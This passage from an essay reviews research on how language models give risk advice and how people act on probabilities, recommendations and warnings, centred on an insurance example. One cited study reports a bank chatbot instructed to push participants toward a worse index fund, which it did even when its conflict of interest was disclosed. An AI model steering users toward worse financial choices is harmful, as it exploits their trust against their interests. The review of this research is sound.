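Their results on timing don't depend on those values. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, so much of the text came after the choice. Still, when the researchers added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the second-choice move was correct, the preference switched in 62.5% of cases even where the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. A recommendation can therefore depend on a single mistaken sentence in the reasoning, at least in a small model choosing between moves on a grid.

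### Chances of success and chances of failure

A 60% chance of success is a 40% chance of failure, and advice should not depend on which figure the user mentions. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' advice does, using 240 invented scenarios divided equally among four areas: health, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. The chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

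The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of comparisons, and the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success and "no" when it mentioned failure. The share of recommendations that changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33% of comparisons, slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

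The researchers then tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios reworded to sound like ordinary conversation.

| Prompt | Recommendations that differed |
|---|---|
| Only success or only failure mentioned | 34.2% |
| Same, with an instruction to work out the other figure | 22.8% |
| Both figures stated | 6.7% |
| Identical wording, asked again | 7.1% |

Stating both figures reduced the disagreement to about the level of random variation. A developer could use software to add the missing figure before the model reads the question, which is cheaper than retraining.

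These results seem to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that wording hardly matters to the strongest models. The difference may arise because Smolin and Wilder's comparison stated the losses or the threshold, while most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios did not give the user's full gains and losses. A model can then assume its own, and the wording may influence what it assumes. "Uncertain" may also be the best answer to many of these questions. Consistency alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that answered "no" to everything would be perfectly consistent.

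Describing probabilities in words instead of numbers also makes models' choices less stable. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and chances, to seven models' choices between lotteries. The theory fitted two models too poorly to describe them, and among the other five, the weight on losses relative to gains ranged from 0.01 to 4, compared with 2.63 for people. The estimates changed when the researchers replaced percentages with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", even though they had first measured the probability each model assigned to each phrase.

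### Coherent advice with the wrong tail

The experiments on stated costs use events that either happen or don't, with a fixed cost for each mistake. Their lowest thresholds are 9% in Yamin and colleagues' work and 5% in Smolin and Wilder's. The government in the earlier example, weighing £2 million against a £1 billion loss, had a threshold of 0.2%, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse its decision. Stating the stakes moved even the best fine-tuned models' beliefs by about two percentage points. The shifts may well be smaller for rare events, but these studies don't measure that.

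A model can also pass every test of coherence and still misjudge a tail. Suppose it correctly gives the fatter-tailed of the two firms described earlier a 1% chance of a loss above £1 million, but takes the firm's tail index (α) to be 3 instead of 1.16. It would then advise against paying £30,000 a year for full cover worth £72,500. Coherence tests would not detect the error, because the 1% estimate stays the same when the premium is mentioned and the advice follows from the model's own figures.

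Scoring by average results can count good advice as a mistake. A cautious person would buy insurance at a probability slightly below the break-even point and decline a bet at a probability slightly above it. Yamin and colleagues' scoring counts both choices as errors. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a higher threshold for bets could reflect risk aversion. Such caution may be right for a user whom one loss could ruin.

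*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a 50–50 gamble and an urn with unknown odds, much like the two urns described earlier, though the prizes were limited. Most chose the 50–50 gamble nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. If this preference carried over to advice, a model might recommend protection whenever the odds were unclear, without giving enough weight to its price.

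### Unlimited payoffs and the risk of ruin

One experiment does use a fat-tailed gamble, the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payout (the third adds a 1-in-8 chance of $8, for instance), so the average is infinite, as it is for a power law with an α of 1.

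Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. At the more variable of two settings, 26 gave a finite price, and the median was $10. That is sensible, since someone with logarithmic utility should pay up to about $8 if they have $100 and about $14 if they have $10,000.

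The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which by their calculation lowers the average payout to $21. At the same setting, 26 of the 28 models now bid that amount. The typical model would pay twice as much for the limited game as for the original, even though the limited game can never pay more. No consistent attitude to risk can explain this. The models probably bid the average when they can calculate it and a modest-sounding number when it is infinite. But even the finite average is a poor guide, because someone who pays $21 loses money in 15 games out of 16, and about half of the average comes from payouts with roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance. When the researchers told the models how much money they had, the bids often changed only slightly or inconsistently.

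*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models go bankrupt when gambling. It gave six older models $100 and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10% of each bet. With every bet fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0–3% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5–72%. In a follow-up with a small Llama model, bankruptcies rose from 5% when it chose its stake once to 85% when it could choose again every round. This points to the decision made just after a loss as a danger for agents that manage money over time. Newer models also lost everything in some runs of *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which had them bet through a football season.

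Other simulations deal with protection more directly. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), insurance coverage reached 82% among firms run by language models, and an average of 1.3 of these firms went bankrupt, compared with 41% and 4.7 among firms that followed fixed rules. The firms following fixed rules may have bought too little cover, and fewer bankruptcies don't prove that the extra premiums were worth paying. In *CrashGym*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have an agent choose between two responses to a simulated market crash, then run both to see how much worse its choice was than the better one. The crash is already on its way, so the agent never has to judge whether protection against an unlikely event is worth its price.

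Developers can also train caution directly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training made models of 9 to 31 billion parameters more risk-averse in situations unlike those in their training. A generally cautious model would still need to know its user's exposure, because a fully insured firm and an uninsured one need different advice.

None of these experiments gives a model a record of fat-tailed losses with an unknown α and asks it to advise someone who could be ruined, and no published experiment seems to do so. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) comes closest. It sometimes shows models 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the odds, but it uses only three basic gambles, with outcomes no larger than thousands. A loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance would be missing from about nine in ten records of 100 payoffs.

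Researchers could build the missing test from the example of the two firms. They would generate fifty years of accounts for each simulated firm, state its capital, offer it a contract and ask the model for advice. With a 1% chance each year of losing more than £1 million, about 60% of the records would contain no such loss, so a good adviser would have to ask about similar firms or how much the owners could afford to lose. The researchers would also need to score the advice over thousands of simulated futures, because the firm would do better without cover in most ten-year futures.

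## What people do with probabilities, recommendations and warnings

Even good advice from a model would help the two firms only if their owners acted on it sensibly. In their 2023 reply to Tetlock, Taleb and colleagues wrote that, in their experience of risk and insurance, decision makers are "usually not well equipped to deal with probabilistic information". They cited no experiments, but psychologists' experiments suggest that they are partly right, especially about rare events.

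### A game about icy roads

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested people with a computer game. Their results appeared in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) and, at greater length, in LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

Each player ran a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter days, the player saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If the player didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, the penalty was $6,000, so the cost threshold was 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Players kept a small share of what they saved, and good play earned them $5 to $10.

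The 304 players came from introductory psychology courses. All of them saw the temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency such as "20 out of 100 days like this". Others saw a recommendation from a program that applied the 17% threshold correctly.

| Added to the temperature forecast | Average daily cost above the minimum | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Did not salt when it was 17–23% | Trust (1–5) |
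|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.8 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.2 |

Players who saw a percentage or a frequency made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. The recommendation brought no significant improvement, although always following it would have given players the lowest possible average cost. On average, players stopped following it after only three days. In a second experiment, with 169 players, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the recommendation to some players and its long-run benefit to others. Neither explanation significantly lowered their costs.

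The figures in the table come from about half the players, who saw the more accurate temperature forecasts first. The rest began with 60 days of forecasts whose errors were twice as large, and for them the format made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. The stated chances of freezing were reliable throughout. If an adviser makes large errors early on, users may therefore ignore its good probabilities later.

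Probabilities helped players tell risky nights from safer ones, but few players worked out when to act. Of the 155 who saw a percentage or a frequency, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. Those who reported a cut-off for salting put it at about 27–31% on average, far above the correct 17%. This explains why players who saw percentages so often left the roads unsalted when the chance was 17–23%.

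Taleb and colleagues asked whether refining an estimate from 15% to 17% makes any practical difference. In this game, that refinement changes the right decision. But salting at 17% saves only $20 on average, and most players who were given percentages wouldn't have salted at either figure.

The game's players were students, not insurance executives, so it only indirectly tests the claim about decision makers. But the benefit of probabilities doesn't seem to depend on a university education. Joslyn reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (2021) that probabilities benefit a broad range of people.

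### One very cold night

LeClerc also gave 294 players a game with a single night of extreme cold. The forecast was between 2°F and 6°F, with a 10–31% chance of 0°F or below, which would be too cold for ordinary salt. Special salt cost $2,000, and players who didn't use it when it was needed faced a $12,000 penalty. Some players saw the percentage. Others saw how the odds of such cold compared with those on a typical winter night, such as "13.5 times greater".

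| Share who bought special salt | 10% chance | 17% | 24% | 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 28% | 38% | 74% | 83% |
| With percentage | 15% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| With relative odds | 41% | 65% | 91% | 91% |

The players who saw percentages made the best decisions on ordinary nights but the worst on the night with the 2°F forecast. That forecast sounds dangerous by itself, and adding "31%" may have reassured them that the worst would probably not happen.

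The roads needed ordinary salt that night anyway, so upgrading to special salt cost only another $1,000. The threshold for the upgrade was therefore 1,000/12,000, or about 8%, and special salt was the right choice in every column. LeClerc used the same 17% threshold for special salt and concluded that relative odds can make people too cautious, because 41% of the players who saw them acted at a 10% chance. With the 8% threshold, the players with relative odds did best at all four levels, and the players with percentages did even worse than LeClerc calculated.

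Relative odds can still mislead, because a danger that becomes ten times as likely may have gone from one in a million to one in 100,000, which few people need to act on. The experiment was also small. Each figure in the table comes from about 24 players, and each player faced the extreme night only once. The lowest probability tested was ten times the 1% chance that the two firms face, and the penalty was a fixed sum. But if people underreact to a 31% chance of a known loss, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a 1% chance of an unknown one.

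### Warnings that are usually wrong

False alarms may explain why players ignored the program's recommendations. In one set of 60 days in the first game, the program recommended salting on 42 days, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of them. LeClerc tested this explanation with 388 new players and a penalty of $5,000, which raised the correct threshold to 20%. The program recommended salting at different thresholds for different players, and half of the players who received recommendations also saw the chance of freezing.

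| Program recommends salt at | Recommendations that were false alarms | Daily cost, recommendation alone | Daily cost, with probability | Daily cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 | $963 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 | $920 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 | $963 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 | $1,138 |

Players who got no recommendation had an average cost of $1,084, the same as those with the most cautious program. Raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the recommendation at the 20% threshold lowered costs and made players more likely to follow it. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) draws the same conclusion.

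The players would have saved money by obeying the program when its threshold was correct, but when the threshold was a 40% chance, they did better than if they had obeyed it.

Warnings of rare disasters would be wrong much more often than any of these. If an adviser warns a government whenever the chance of a disaster reaches 0.2%, up to 499 warnings in 500 will be false alarms. People outside the laboratory do tolerate some false alarms. LeClerc cites a hurricane analysis that found that most people who evacuate needlessly will evacuate again. But 40% of residents ignored orders to leave before Hurricane Ike in 2008, even though officials warned of "certain death". *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites several studies of drivers in which frequent false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference.

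### Doctors, savers and AI advice

The program in the road game always applied a fixed threshold. AI systems now advise on harder decisions, and their advice can be poor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how 228 American critical care doctors chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in up to six difficult written cases. Some saw one treatment recommended by an AI system, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Five experts had already rated every possible choice.

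| Advice | Doctors' choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors did significantly better when given a recommended treatment than when given treatments to avoid, but neither group differed significantly from doctors without advice. The recommendations were often wrong, and many doctors used a poor one as a starting point and chose a similar but better treatment. Correcting a recommendation this way depends on expertise, so the owner of a small firm might not be able to do the same with bad advice about insurance. The study did not test giving doctors a probability on its own.

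Giving people evidence instead of a recommendation has not worked well either. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz gave people evidence for and against each possibility. They made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly.

In financial experiments, people partly follow AI advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, both produced by older OpenAI models from the same product information. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried through to people's final choices. Four in five revised their choice, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half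 the distance on average. The advice changed how much risk people took, but had no detectable effect on their expected return relative to that risk.

A chatbot can also push people towards a worse product. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg had participants choose between two index funds, one of which would pay less whatever the market did. A chatbot instructed to promote the better fund raised the share who chose it by 23.6 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by 29.3 points. The effect was just as strong when participants knew that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Untrained human advisers who earned a commission had a smaller effect.

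Advice may have less influence when the question is mainly about values. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom chose how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred advice from ChatGPT to advice from a person, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Insurance involves both factual questions and questions about values, because a firm's owner has to estimate the losses and decide how bad losing the business would be.

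### Three notes about the same insurance

Consider again the firm that could buy full cover for losses above £1 million at £30,000 a year, but doesn't know whether its tail index, α, is 3 or 1.16. An adviser that gives only a probability could write:

> There is a 1% chance that your firm will lose more than £1 million this year.

The owner then has to estimate how large such a loss might be. An owner who assumes it would be exactly £1 million would divide the premium by the loss, get a threshold of 3%, and turn down the cover. But if α is 1.16, such losses average £7.25 million, which lowers the threshold to about 0.4% and makes the cover worth buying.

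A payoff-weighted recommendation could read:

> I recommend buying the cover. Without it, losses above £1 million would cost £43,750 a year on average, more than the £30,000 premium. This assumes that the mild tail and the fat tail are equally likely, that every pound lost matters equally and that the firm must pay losses of any size. I would not recommend the cover if you think the fat tail has less than a 26% chance.

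With this recommendation, the owner doesn't have to do the arithmetic but still has to judge the assumptions. Most owners can't tell whether the chance of the fat tail is 20% or 50%. They are better able to judge whether the firm would really have to pay losses no matter how large.

Advice on the cover as a tail hedge could read:

> This cover limits your firm's loss to £1 million a year, plus the £30,000 premium. There is a 90% chance that you will pay £300,000 in premiums over ten years and make no claim. The cover will fail if the insurer cannot pay, the policy excludes the cause of the loss or you stop renewing. It is worth buying if a loss of several million pounds would close the firm and you can afford the premium every year.

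The owner must still decide whether safety is worth the premium, and that depends on how fat the tail is. Suppose the firm would close after any loss above £5 million, and the owner can lose no more than that sum. The premium exceeds the owner's average saving by £5,800 a year if α is 1.16 (the fat tail) and by £15,200 if α is 3 (the mild tail). To justify the premium, closure would have to cause further harm equal to this excess divided by the yearly chance of closure. That is about £3.8 million with the fat tail and £190 million with the mild tail, a figure few owners would accept. The advice to hedge doesn't include the chance of closure, but the owner can't judge the premium without some idea of it.

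### Who supplies the values

The main argument for giving only a probability is that it leaves value judgments to the user. One owner might dread losing a family business, while another would happily start again, and both can use the same 1% estimate of that risk. Other people can also check an adviser's probabilities against outcomes, given enough cases.

But many users don't know how to combine a probability with their own stakes, as LeClerc's players showed. A bare number can also affect behaviour in ways that don't reflect the user's values. On the coldest night, the players who had seen a percentage bought the least protection, although they had the same stakes as everyone else. An adviser could help by adding a break-even figure, for example that the cover pays for itself on average only if losses above £1 million average more than £3 million. The owner would still need evidence about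 the size of losses, but would know what to ask about.

Recommendations spare users arithmetic that few of them do, but every recommendation also includes a judgement about which losses matter and how much. The two portfolios in Choi and colleagues' experiment were based on the same facts about the products, yet how much risk people took depended partly on which one they saw. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that some models have a steady attitude to risk. This makes their advice more predictable, but the user may not share that attitude.

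The sample recommendation to buy the cover also depends on whose losses the adviser counts. If the owners can lose no more than £5 million, and the two tails are equally likely, losses above £1 million cost them an average of only £19,500 a year. If only their losses count, the adviser should tell them to decline the cover, unless closing the firm would do them further harm. The rest of the £43,750 falls on others, such as suppliers and lenders whom the firm could no longer pay. The adviser should at least make clear whether it has counted only its client's losses, which would leave those people exposed, or everyone's, which would mean asking the client to pay for other people's safety.

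Defenders of recommendations can answer that the adviser should ask for the user's preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI systems that learn preferences from a person's written description with those that learn them from the person's past choices between lotteries. Either method could help with ordinary risks, but choices between small lotteries are little guide to how someone would value a business they could lose.

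The adviser can also state its assumptions, as in the sample note. However, a short rationale made no detectable difference in the pension experiment, and explanations didn't help LeClerc's players. Those explanations mostly justified the advice, though, and neither experiment tested giving users a condition that would reverse it, such as "if your owners can lose no more than £5 million, do not buy", which users can check against their own situation.

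Hedging advice needs less precision about the tail, as the bakery example showed, but protection has a definite cost, and its users get little feedback on whether it is worth paying for. They may drop it too soon, as LeClerc's players did with their recommendations, or keep it for no good reason. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment with a useless treatment, in which 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Participants still gave it to 78% of the patients whom an AI system had labelled highly sensitive to it, compared with 37% of those with the opposite label. A firm that buys protection and never has a large loss could also keep paying for it out of habit.

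Someone who has paid a £30,000 premium ten times without making a claim may feel that each year was a false alarm, although it was not. Telling LeClerc's players in advance that the benefit would come only in the long run did not improve their decisions. The firm and its adviser could instead agree at the start on what would make them reconsider the insurance, such as a higher premium or enough capital to survive a £10 million loss. This would give them grounds other than impatience or habit for deciding whether to renew.

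These forms of advice also work together. The best evidence is LeClerc's false-alarm experiment, in which adding a probability to a recommendation improved decisions even when the recommendation was already correct. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that when an AI system says only that something is "more likely", people may not know how strong the evidence is, because the phrase could describe a 51% chance or a 95% chance.

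The benefit of adding a recommendation to a probability is less clear. In another of LeClerc's games, with 178 players, those who saw both a percentage and a recommendation averaged $1,034 in daily costs, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc did not include a group that saw only the percentage. Players who saw both still tended to underprotect, leaving the roads unsalted on 60% of nights with a 17–23% chance of freezing.

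A combined note to the firm could begin with the recommendation and the 1% chance, then give the condition that would reverse the advice, the price of the cover and the main ways the cover could fail. It should be short, since some of the doctors who saw several options found them confusing. None of these experiments compares all three kinds of advice, but *Behavioral Responses to Robust vs. Stochastic Optimization Recommendations in Inventory Decisions* (2025) describes a design that comes close. Players order bags of ice without knowing what demand will be, and get either no recommendation, one from a method that uses probabilities, or one from a method that guards against bad cases.

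### Who answers for the advice

Financial regulation already separates what the client must supply from what the adviser must do. The EU and UK rules described at the start forbid a firm from recommending an investment without knowing the client's capacity for loss, which is how much the client can afford to lose. Capacity for loss differs from risk tolerance, which is how much risk the client is willing to take. Two business owners might both be willing to take risks, but a £5 million loss would close a firm with £1.75 million in capital, while a firm with £10 million would stay in business.

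An adviser following this standard could state the 1% chance without knowing anything about the firm's capital, but it would have to ask about that capital before recommending that the firm buy or decline the cover. The rules apply to investment advice, not to this insurance contract, but they offer a sensible model for it. They might also not apply to the developer of a general chatbot, even if people use it for investment advice. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get information about investments, and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

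Choi and colleagues point out that AI lacks the credentials, experience and accountability of a human adviser. It can't compensate a client or lose a licence, so a person or company has to answer for what it recommends. The rules already require this of firms that use automated systems. Disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute, because people in Greubel and colleagues' experiment followed a bank's chatbot just as readily when they knew about the conflict.

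A developer could try to avoid responsibility by having its system give only probabilities. This would be reasonable for a weather service with millions of unknown users. It is harder to defend for a system that has a firm's accounts and the insurer's offer, and can detect that the owner is about to treat a £7 million loss as a £1 million one.

Holding advisers responsible for every bad outcome would recreate the forecaster's dilemma and encourage them to recommend too much cover. It is fairer to judge the advice on what the adviser knew and asked at the time. Suppose the firm declines the cover on an AI system's advice and then loses £20 million. If the system had assumed an α of 3 without evidence, or never asked about the firm's capital, its provider should be held responsible. If it had explained that the tail might be much fatter and that a large loss would close the firm, and the owner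 had decided to take the risk, the owner would be mainly responsible.
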